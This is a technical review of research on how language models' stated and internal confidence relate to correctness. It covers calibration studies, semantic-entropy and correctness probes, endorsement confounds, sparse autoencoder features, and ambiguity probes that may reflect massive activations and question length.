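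Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a probability for each. Of the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open, it solved nine, or 10%, although its average forecast was 62%. The ECE was 0.513. The forecasts were much better at ranking the problems than at matching the success rate, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved three of the eight problems with forecasts in the 80s, but only two of the 42 with forecasts in the 50s. Dividing every forecast by six would make the average almost exactly right and leave the ranking unchanged. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes.

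Training can reduce calibration error without making a model's confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. They then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of z − (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This reward favours correct answers and penalises poor calibration. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model could learn only from the confidence values it sampled, and it rarely sampled low ones, so it mostly shifted between a few high values. On a harder test, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

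Accuracy does not reliably predict calibration either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

P(IK) shows how calibration can fail on new tasks even when the ranking holds up. Kadavath and colleagues trained one version on trivia questions alone and another on all four tasks in this table:

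| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, all four | Brier, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |

The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its Brier score was not far below the 0.25 baseline from always predicting 0.5. On story completion, it gave uniformly low probabilities and scored much worse than that baseline.

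The format of a question also affects calibration. The largest model in the study, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and the model chose that option too rarely. Good calibration over a list of options does not show that the model can tell when all of them are wrong, because it requires only weighing the options against each other.

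### Reading semantic entropy from one hidden state

Measuring semantic entropy takes a lot of compute because the model must generate about ten answers to every question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to estimate it from a single hidden state. For each question, they recorded a hidden state while the model produced its most likely answer, then sampled ten more answers and calculated their semantic entropy. They divided the questions into high and low entropy at the threshold that made the entropy within each group as uniform as possible, and trained logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. The training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the labels come from the model's sampled answers.

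The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse when applied to the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. On a biomedical dataset, the probe for Llama-2-7B did very well even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues suspect that it was simply detecting yes-no questions, which usually have low semantic entropy because they allow few different answers.

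A more direct test used trivia questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. Adding the passage raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and reduced its semantic entropy by 73%. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had never been trained on questions with passages. In principle, a probe could respond only to the presence of a passage, and testing it with irrelevant passages would have checked for this. Kadavath and colleagues included incorrect and distracting hints when they tested P(IK) on mathematics problems, and they report that it responded appropriately.

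Kossen and colleagues also used their entropy probes to predict whether answers were wrong, and compared them with probes trained on correctness itself. On familiar tasks, both did about equally well. On new tasks, the entropy probes' AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, although they were trained without correctness labels. One possible reason is that correctness probes learn features specific to their dataset, such as which topics a model tends to get wrong. Another is that a model's uncertainty is easier to read from its hidden states than correctness, which also depends on facts outside the model.

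### How stated confidence forms

A model could work out a confidence rating only when a prompt requests one, or it could assess an answer while processing it and retrieve the result later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for the second, mainly in Gemma 3 27B.

The most informative position was the line break immediately after the answer. The request for a rating comes later in the prompt, so the hidden state at the line break cannot depend on it. The researchers intervened there in several ways:

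- Steering the hidden state towards high or low confidence changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the next token had no effect.
- Replacing the answer's token representations with averages reduced the rating to the lowest class. Restoring only the original hidden state at the line break partly recovered it.
- Copying this hidden state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, although the second question and its answer stayed the same.

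In a shorter prompt, the researchers also blocked attention between positions. When the token that produces the rating could not attend to the line break, about 21% of ratings changed, compared with about 10% in a control. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed no more ratings than the control did. The rating therefore seems to depend on an assessment that the model has already made.

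This assessment contains more than the answer's probability. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while a linear probe at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra information as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average log probability of the answer's tokens did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

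A later experiment suggests that some of the extra information may be about whether the model will commit to its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Confidence based on token probabilities showed no reliable difference. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could not account for still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64), but not correctness (0.49).

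Probes on Gemma 4 31B showed the same difference. From the hidden state just after the answer, they predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66. Some gap is expected because the model makes the decision, while correctness depends on the facts. The results for stated confidence are harder to explain this way, since token probabilities predicted both outcomes about equally well. A probe trained to predict stated confidence may therefore detect the model's readiness to commit to an answer rather than its evidence for it.

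Token probabilities seem closer to a measure of evidence, at least in simple tasks. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed models images and asked, for example, which of two patches had more contrast. They measured the difference between the scores (logits) that the model gave to the two possible answers. Among images of equal difficulty, models were more often correct when this difference was larger. In Qwen 2.5 7B, as the images became easier, the difference grew when the model was right and shrank when it was wrong. A noisy estimate of the evidence would behave this way, because when the evidence is strong, noise that causes an error usually pushes the estimate only just past the boundary between the two answers. In complex visual reasoning, the difference still predicted correctness, but the full pattern disappeared.

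### Do models know truths they do not state?

Probes are often more accurate than a model's own answers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu et al., 2023) compared probes with direct questions about whether statements were true. In many cases, the probes did better because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they gave more answers that were both confident and correct. This offers another explanation for the accuracy gap, which some researchers have taken as a sign that the model knows the truth but does not state it. Sometimes each method did better on different statements, and combining them improved accuracy further.

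Calibration alone can raise accuracy. Suppose that a model judges 100 statements, half of them true, and is biased towards "true". It gives a probability of 0.8 to 50 statements, 30 of which are true, and a probability of 0.6 to the rest, 20 of which are true. Since every probability is above 0.5, the model labels all the statements true and is right about 50. Now suppose that a probe returns 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. The probe is perfectly calibrated and labels 60 statements correctly, although all its probabilities are close to 0.5. It ranks the statements exactly as the model did, with an AUROC of 0.60 in both cases, so the gain comes from correcting a bias rather than from finding hidden knowledge.

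Simple adjustments to a model's outputs can have similar effects. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback was badly overconfident, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this. A fair test of hidden knowledge should therefore compare the probe with recalibrated outputs. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes for the correct option were more accurate than the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Higher accuracy alone does not show whether such probes detected extra knowledge or corrected a bias, such as a preference for a certain option letter.

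In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by measuring only ranking. Their measure works like an AUROC within each question, so recalibration that preserves the order of the answers cannot change it. They tested three models on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, with up to 1,000 sampled answers per question. A linear probe ranked the answers better than the token probabilities or P(True), by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

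This is much better evidence that hidden states contain information missing from the outputs. The comparison still favours the probe somewhat, because the probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions with labelled answers and the output-based scores were not. The ranking also doesn't show how confident the model is. A correct answer with a probability of 0.2 ranks first if every alternative has 0.1, but a model in that state is uncertain, so describing it as knowing the truth and withholding it would be misleading.

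## Telling error apart from uncertainty

A probe that ranks correct answers above wrong ones may be detecting confidence rather than correctness, because models are usually more confident when they are right. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) reports that, on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the entropy of DeepSeek-v3.2's answer probabilities averaged 0.844 nats (1.22 bits) when it answered correctly and 1.567 nats (2.26 bits) when it did not. Labelling answers as correct or wrong therefore also roughly separates confident answers from unsure ones.

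Suppose a model gives 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, with this mix of confidence:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 40 | 20 |
| Unsure | 10 | 30 |

Suppose a model gives 50 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, and is confident in 40 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. A probe that detects only confidence gives every confident answer one score and every other answer a lower one. Of the 2,500 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, it ranks 40 × 30 = 1,200 correctly and 10 × 20 = 200 incorrectly, and the other 1,100 are ties. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (1,200 + 550)/2,500 = 0.70, even though it detects correctness only through confidence. Among answers with the same level of confidence, its AUROC is 0.5. To separate the two properties, researchers need both correct and wrong answers at each level of confidence. They can then vary correctness while holding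 confidence fixed, or vary confidence while holding correctness fixed.

Confident errors are common enough to let researchers tell error apart from uncertainty. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and that hedging separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the typical probability per token was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for wrong ones, with heavy overlap between the two distributions.

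Without such a design, it is often unclear whether a correctness probe adds anything to output confidence. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found that, on code-writing models, a probe scored slightly higher than token entropy for DiffuCoder (AUROC 0.842 against 0.838) and lower than the log probability of the answer for Qwen2.5-Coder (0.677 against 0.703). The difficulty of the question also matters. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, across questions, hidden states early in the reasoning added little beyond answer length, token confidence and difficulty. But they could still be used to separate a correct from a wrong answer to the same question, where difficulty cannot explain the result because it is the same for both answers.

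### Features for uncertainty and for error

In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the four combinations to sort sparse autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For half of the MMLU test questions, about 7,000, they computed the entropy of each model's probabilities for the four answer letters. They counted answers in the lowest quarter of entropies as confident and those in the highest quarter as unsure, and left out the middle half.

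They then tested whether each feature's activations tended to rank higher on unsure correct answers than on confident correct ones, and separately whether they tended to rank higher on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones. A feature passed a test if its activations ranked higher in the predicted direction with a p-value below 0.05.

| Type of feature | Passed for unsure answers | Passed for wrong answers | Llama | Gemma |
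|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | yes | no | 700 | 7,766 |
| Pure incorrectness | no | yes | 255 | 3,778 |
| Confounded | yes | yes | 102 | 934 |

"Pure" refers only to these two tests, so a pure uncertainty feature might also respond to a question's subject or difficulty. Some uncertainty features were over six standard deviations more active on unsure answers, while differences for the other two types stayed below 0.8 standard deviations.

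Patel and colleagues tested whether the models use these features by setting a feature's activation to zero at the last token and letting the model continue. They did this for up to five features of each type per layer.

- Suppressing a single uncertainty feature could do serious damage. The worst case lowered accuracy by 10.21 percentage points in Llama and 8.70 in Gemma, both in late layers.
- Suppressing a single incorrectness feature usually did almost nothing. The average change in accuracy was −0.03 points over 137 features in Llama and −0.01 points over 195 in Gemma.
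- Suppressing 55 selected confounded features together raised Llama's accuracy on the other half of the questions from 61.91% to 63.01% and reduced its average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. In Gemma, suppressing 39 such features raised accuracy from 67.65% to 67.85% and reduced entropy from 0.529 to 0.278. Random features that passed the same selection had almost no effect.

Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty features are essential, incorrectness features are inert and confounded features are harmful. The conclusion about confounded features depends on how they selected them. They kept a confounded feature only if suppressing it on its own reduced entropy without lowering accuracy. When they selected for lower entropy alone, suppressing the resulting 86 features cut Llama's accuracy by 10.78 points.

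The fall in entropy is also not clearly an improvement. With four options, an average entropy of 0.205 implies that Llama gave its preferred answer an average probability of at least 0.85, although only 63% of its answers were correct. Before the suppression, that average was at most about 0.76, and 62% of answers were correct. The suppression therefore made Llama more overconfident, while accuracy rose only slightly, by about 77 of 7,021 questions in Llama and 14 in Gemma.

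Of the three types of feature, confounded features best predicted whether an answer was correct. Answering only when three of them at layer 18 of Llama predicted at least a 60% chance of being right raised accuracy to 81%, on 53% of the questions. Offering the model an "I don't know" option raised it only to 64%. But the three features had an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 for output entropy, so the result does not show that they carry information beyond output entropy. Their practical advantage is that they are available little more than halfway through the network, before the model has computed its answer probabilities.

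### Whether incorrectness features detect errors

The evidence that the pure incorrectness features track errors is weak. If models had features that reliably tracked confident errors but made no use of those features, that would be strong evidence that error and uncertainty are separate inside the model.

Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. Among 10,000 features unrelated to correctness, about 500 would reach a p-value below 0.05 by chance, and about 250 of those would be more active on wrong answers, which is roughly the number of pure incorrectness features in Llama. Features that passed by chance should not predict correctness on new data, and classifiers trained on the incorrectness features did perform close to chance on the held-out questions. This test was somewhat unfair, because the researchers had defined the features by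 comparing confident answers but evaluated the classifiers on answers of every confidence level. Testing them on held-out confident answers alone would be better.

The classification is also unstable. When Patel and colleagues divided the answers at the median entropy instead of using only the lowest and highest quarters, just 7.5% of Llama's pure incorrectness features and 16.4% of Gemma's kept their category. Most of the others became confounded, while 90.2% of Llama's confounded features stayed confounded. They reply that the stricter split by quarters isolates the cleanest cases, and that those are the ones they found to be inert.

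Even the stricter split does not hold confidence constant, because entropy still varies within the lowest quarter. Wrong answers there may tend to have higher entropy than correct ones, so a feature that responds to slight uncertainty could be mistaken for an incorrectness feature. Matching each confident wrong answer with a correct one of equal entropy would rule this out.

Another explanation is that the signal for correctness is spread over many features. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 24,576 features at one layer of the small model GPT-2 and did correct for multiple tests. Only 307 correlated significantly with correctness, and each explained less than 6% of its variation, whereas linear probes explained more than 35%. If the same is true of larger models, a single feature would predict errors poorly and suppressing it would change little, even if the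 model used the combined signal.

The method of selection may matter as well. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, cite Patel and colleagues as an example of choosing features by how their activations vary with some behaviour. They prove that such observations do not generally determine what an intervention will do. Suppose two features always have the same activation, but the output depends only on the second. Both are perfectly correlated with the output, yet suppressing the first has no effect. Guo and colleagues propose choosing features by the expected effect of the intervention instead,

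α = E[Δ(x)·∇F(x)],

where Δ(x) is the change the intervention makes to the hidden state x, and the gradient ∇F(x) measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in x. In four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, features chosen this way had larger effects when suppressed than features chosen by rank tests like the one Patel and colleagues used. This held for every combination of model and task.

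Guo and colleagues did not retest the incorrectness features, and their result does not imply that those features have hidden effects, but a rank test could have missed other features through which a model responds to its own errors. Suppression is also an insensitive test here. When a model has made a confident error, any internal sign of the error did not prevent it, so removing that sign should change little, and strengthening it would be more informative.

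### Confident misconceptions

Researchers can choose questions that provoke confident errors instead of searching for such errors among ordinary questions. Cho and colleagues mainly used TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and gave 11 models both correct and incorrect answers to read. Linear probes separated the correct answers from the incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97.

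Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on semantic entropy instead of correctness failed to separate wrong answers from correct ones. They give no figure for these probes, but they report an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy itself, so even a probe that reproduced it perfectly would do little better than guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, with wide variation in both groups. Entropy probes had done better in tests by Kossen and colleagues, but those tests used more ordinary questions. When a question involves a widely shared misconception, a model can give the same wrong answer each time, which keeps semantic entropy low.

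The choice of dataset also explains much of the correctness probe's advantage over the model's own assessment. For Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues compared P(True) with a probe that classifies a hidden state by its distance from the average correct and average wrong states:

| Dataset | AUROC of P(True) | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
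| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

On TruthfulQA, the hidden states thus contain information that separates correct answers from misconceptions when P(True) does not. This information may not be about truth, however. TruthfulQA's questions were selected because people often get them wrong, so a probe trained on them could learn to give popular answers low scores. Cho and colleagues tested their probe on reworded answers, but the rewording only added phrases such as "Simply put", which do not change how popular an answer is.

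A probe that had learned to reject popular answers should fail on ordinary questions, where the popular answer is often right. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did transfer poorly, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on the other three datasets. They scored below 0.5 on HaluEval, a benchmark of made-up answers, although a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Training on several datasets raised the transfer scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 in models with at least a billion parameters. These scores are better evidence for a shared signal, but that signal could be the models' own estimate of whether an answer is true, since P(True) also performs well on the ordinary datasets.

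Cho and colleagues also steered Qwen2-7B with the probe's direction. The model's error rate on TruthfulQA was 61% at one extreme of steering and 52% at the other, while random directions had almost no effect. The probe's direction therefore affects the model's answers, unlike the features that Patel and colleagues suppressed. However, steering a model away from popular answers would also reduce its errors on this benchmark.

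### Correct answers that a model rejects

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) directly tests whether correctness probes follow the model's own judgement. Lu measures that judgement by asking the model "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" rather than by using output entropy. Lu counts an answer as endorsed if the model gives "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 and as rejected if that probability is at most 0.3, and discards answers in between.

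A model usually endorses correct answers and rejects wrong ones, so most answers cannot show whether a probe tracks correctness or endorsement. The ally trials in Jayabahu's game have the same limitation. Telling the two apart requires correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. A probe for correctness should rank the rejected correct answers higher, and a probe for endorsement should rank the endorsed wrong answers higher.

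Let μ be the average hidden state of a group, with C or W for correct or wrong and E or R for endorsed or rejected. Lu defines an endorsement direction and a correctness direction as

w_E = [(μ_CE − μ_CR) + (μ_WE − μ_WR)]/2

w_C = [(μ_CE − μ_WE) + (μ_CR − μ_WR)]/2.

Each direction averages two comparisons that hold the other label fixed. A probe trained only on cases where the labels agree uses

w_mix = μ_CE − μ_WR = w_E + w_C.

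On the conflict cases, its average score for wrong endorsed answers minus its average score for correct rejected ones is

w_mix·(μ_WE − μ_CR) = (w_E + w_C)·(w_E − w_C) = |w_E|² − |w_C|².

The algebra is the same as for negated statements. If the endorsement direction is longer, the probe ranks the conflict cases backwards. In the example below, the first coordinate represents correctness and the second represents endorsement, so w_mix = (2, 4).

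| Answer | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, endorsed | (1, 2) | 10 |
| Wrong, endorsed | (−1, 2) | 6 |
| Correct, rejected | (1, −2) | −6 |
| Wrong, rejected | (−1, −2) | −10 |

The hidden states in this example separate correctness from endorsement perfectly. Only the probe merges them.

Lu tested four instruction-tuned models on mathematics problems and on questions about which actor played a film role. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer, chose one of each at random, and required a confident judgement of both. Lu took the hidden states from the last token of the answer, before the model saw the follow-up question. Lu fitted the directions on one subject and tested them on conflict cases from the other, averaging over the middle and later layers.

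The next table includes an ordinary difference-in-means probe, which Lu trained on correctness labels alone. The last two columns give the probability that a correct answer the model rejected scores higher than a wrong answer it endorsed.

| Model | Training → test | Endorsement direction, for endorsement | Correctness direction, for correctness | Ordinary probe, for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
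| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.278 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.433 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.279 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.126 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.314 |

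The endorsement direction always transfers. The ordinary probe ranks conflict cases by endorsement in all eight tests, even though it was trained without endorsement labels. The correctness direction does too, which is more surprising because its definition balances endorsed and rejected answers. The pattern also holds on MMLU and TruthfulQA, where endorsement directions scored between 0.544 and 0.823 and correctness directions between 0.206 and 0.487.

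Poor transfer is only part of the reason. When Lu trained and tested on different questions from the same subject, the correctness direction still scored below 0.5 in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, where it reached 0.693. This is consistent with Lu's equations, in which the correctness direction's average score for correct rejected answers minus its average for wrong endorsed ones is |w_C|² − w_C·w_E. The difference is negative if w_C tilts far enough towards w_E. Differences in the strength of endorsement could cause such a tilt. A model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for correct answers and 0.75 for wrong ones, but Lu's method labels both as endorsed. The entropy quartiles that Patel and colleagues used have the same weakness.

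Lu ruled out several simpler explanations for the gap between the endorsement and correctness directions. The gap remained in all eight transfers after adjusting for the answer's length and log probability, and when Lu fitted the directions to differences between answers to the same question. Random directions and shuffled labels did not reproduce it. Some of the film questions were ambiguous, partly because the role was listed only as "Himself", so an answer marked wrong could be right on another reading. Removing the 159 questions with more than one listed actor changed the gap by at most 0.03.

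Endorsement also differs from the probability of the answer. On the film conflicts, the log probability tended to be higher for the correct answers that the models rejected than for the wrong answers that they endorsed, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.69. On the mathematics conflicts, it tended to be higher for the endorsed wrong answers. Endorsement could instead reflect familiarity, fluency, a general tendency to say "No" or commitment to an answer. Lu's measure does not distinguish among these.

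The sample is also unusual because it excludes questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, and those it judges with low confidence. Llama-3.1-8B confidently rejected 1,853 of the 2,780 correct film answers in the sample, which is unlikely to be typical of its ordinary output. The results therefore show which property these probes track when correctness and endorsement conflict, but not how often they conflict. They also cover only directions computed from averages, in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Lu did not use these directions to steer the models.

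### How much of a correctness score is endorsement

Conflict cases show which property affects a probe's score more, but the other could still affect it. Lu estimated both contributions from all four groups, comparing answers to the same question and coding each label as +1 or −1. In the transferred correctness direction, the coefficient was between 0.35 and 0.69 for endorsement and between 0.10 and 0.23 for correctness, so endorsement had two to four times as much influence on the score. Correctness had a small positive influence in every transfer, so the score does not reflect endorsement alone. However, part of the influence attributed to correctness could again come from stronger endorsement of correct answers.

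Some findings seem to conflict with this. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that Miao and Ungar found the direction of a linear accuracy probe to be nearly perpendicular to the direction behind a model's stated confidence. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a truth probe is nearly perpendicular to a probe separating falsehoods that people of some era believed from other falsehoods. However, those beliefs were held by people of that era rather than by the model. Perpendicular directions can also give the same scores. For example, if all hidden states lie on the line (t, t), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) give each state the same score. Testing the accuracy and confidence directions on confident wrong answers and unconfident right ones would be more informative than measuring the angle between them.

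A probe that tracks whether a model endorses a statement can be useful for reading the model's beliefs, but it will miss many of the errors that the model would not detect.

This may explain why correctness probes do worse on a model's own answers. On CommonsenseQA, Cho and colleagues' probe for Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.957 on answers supplied by the researchers, but only 0.688 on answers the model had chosen itself. A model probably rejects many of the wrong answers that researchers supply and endorses most of those it chooses. Endorsement then varies less among its own answers, so it is less useful for detecting the wrong ones.

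## Ambiguity: what probes and interventions find

An answer that is wrong on one reading of a question can be right on another, so Lu repeated the analysis without the film questions that had several listed actors. To study ambiguity, researchers pair an ambiguous text with a clarified version and compare the model's hidden states for the two. But clarifying a text usually also makes it longer, and the most striking result about ambiguity in hidden states may depend on the added length.

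### Datasets of ambiguous text

AmbigQA's annotators looked for questions with several plausible interpretations and rewrote each one to fit only one. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" does not specify a sport, and one clarified version adds "NBA". SituatedQA covers questions whose answers depend on a time or place. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, give the example "Who was the president in 1989?", which becomes clear if you add "in Russia".

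The clarified question about Russia presupposes something false, since neither Russia nor the Soviet Union had an office of president in 1989. Uncertainty in a model's answer would therefore be reasonable, even though the dataset counts the question as clear.

The questions in these two datasets mostly lack context. AmbiEnt contains sentences whose words or structure allow several readings. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, turned it into 1,133 pairs of an ambiguous sentence and a clear one, covering four types of ambiguity:

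| Type | Pairs | Ambiguous sentence | What the clear versions specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 621 | I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car | The speaker is worried, or is breaking bad news |
| Lexical | 305 | John and Anna are married | Each has a spouse, or they are married to each other |
| Scopal | 112 | The novel has not been banned in many schools | Many schools have not banned it, or it is false that many have |
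| Syntactic | 95 | There will be more interesting seminars | A larger number of seminars, or seminars of greater interest |

"Scopal" refers to how much of the sentence a word such as "not" applies to. If half of all schools have banned the novel, the scopal example is true on one reading and false on the other.

### Asking models whether a question is ambiguous

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether models could detect ambiguity when prompted. They used 1,000 ambiguous and 1,000 clear questions from each question dataset. One prompt gave labelled examples and asked for a True or False verdict. Two others told the model to answer or ask a clarifying question, and asking one counted as a verdict of "ambiguous".

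Accuracy was 47% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. In a fourth method, the model rewrote the question more clearly, and ambiguity was judged by whether this reduced the entropy of the model's output. Its accuracy was 54% to 62%. The three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about how larger and newer models would do.

### A probe that needs only one to three coordinates

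The same models' hidden states separated the two classes almost perfectly. For each question, Zhang and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all tokens at layer 14. They then trained a logistic regression probe on 400 questions of each class and tested it on the other 2,000.

To find out which coordinates the probe relied on, Zhang and colleagues ranked them by the size of their weights and added random noise to the highest-ranked ones. Accuracy fell sharply when they added noise to just one coordinate in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, but Llama 3.1 8B required three. They call these coordinates "ambiguity-encoding neurons" and trained new probes on them alone.

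| Model | Dataset | Best prompt | Probe on all coordinates | Probe on key coordinates | Number of key coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | AmbigQA | 53.0% | 93.3% | 90.3% | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | SituatedQA | 58.5% | 94.1% | 92.4% | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AmbigQA | 60.3% | 90.7% | 88.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SituatedQA | 54.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 3 |
| Gemma 7B | AmbigQA | 51.9% | 95.3% | 92.0% | 1 |
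| Gemma 7B | SituatedQA | 50.4% | 97.1% | 96.9% | 1 |

Within each model, the key coordinates were the same for both datasets, and probes trained on one dataset transferred well to the other. The signal appeared early, and accuracy stopped rising before layer 5 in all three models. In Gemma, the single coordinate was already over 90% accurate at layer 2.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models detect ambiguity early and encode it in a very compact form. This would be surprising, because a model has to combine several words with knowledge about governments to detect that "the president in 1989" needs a country, and truth probes for much simpler facts usually work best in the middle layers. The noise experiment also does not show that the model relies on these coordinates, because they added the noise to the averages that the probe reads and not to the running model.

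### Massive activations and question length

The key coordinate in Mistral 7B is number 2070. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, that this coordinate takes a very large value on a few tokens, mostly the first word, punctuation marks and words such as "of". They call a value massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size. In the related model Mixtral-8x7B, which has massive activations at the same coordinate, the largest reached 7,100, while the median was 0.3.

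Massive activations hardly depend on the text. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest averaged −1,277.5 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 14.6. When Sun and colleagues replaced the massive values with their averages, the model worked as well as before, so the small variations mattered little to its performance. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports similar stability across tasks in Qwen3-4B, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) compares these nearly constant states to built-in parameters.

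Zhang and colleagues do not mention massive activations or report how long their questions are. The following explanation is therefore an inference from combining their results with those of other researchers. Suppose a coordinate has a massive value A on the first token and ordinary values on the rest. If the ordinary values add up to r, the average over T tokens is

(A + r)/T ≈ A/T.

The average shrinks as the question gets longer, and clarified questions are usually longer. A probe that reads this coordinate could therefore separate many ambiguous questions from clear ones by length alone.

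Llama 3.1 8B provides a numerical example. Its key coordinates are 788, 1384 and 4062. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, found the model's two largest massive activations on the first token, at coordinates 788 and 1384, with average values of −300.5 and −274.75. For coordinate 788, ignoring the other tokens, the averages would be:

| Tokens in the input | Average at coordinate 788 |
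|---|---|
| 10 | −30.1 |
| 12 | −25.0 |
| 50 | −6.0 |
| 52 | −5.8 |

Two extra tokens change the average of a ten-token input by 5, while typical coordinate values are well below 1. If a chat template adds 40 tokens to every question, the same two tokens change the average by only about 0.2, but it still depends on length.

The coordinates are unlikely to match by accident. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates per hidden state, so the chance that three chosen at random include both 788 and 1384 is about 1 in 2.8 million. Raman and colleagues list only the two largest massive activations, so the third key coordinate, 4062, remains unexplained.

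The first token also cannot carry information about whether the question is ambiguous, because it cannot attend to later tokens. If Zhang and colleagues' inputs began with the special start token that these models normally use, A was the same for every question, and the average could vary only with T and the ordinary values on the other tokens.

Other findings support this explanation for Mistral. Apple's published index of unusually important single weights lists one for Mistral-7B v0.1, which writes to coordinate 2070 from the second layer. Sun and colleagues saw Mistral's massive activations form in the same layer, early enough to explain why Zhang and colleagues' probes worked before layer 5. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) reports that putting a start token before the input moves Mistral's massive activation from the first punctuation mark to that token. This leaves only one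 massive value to average, as the formula assumes.

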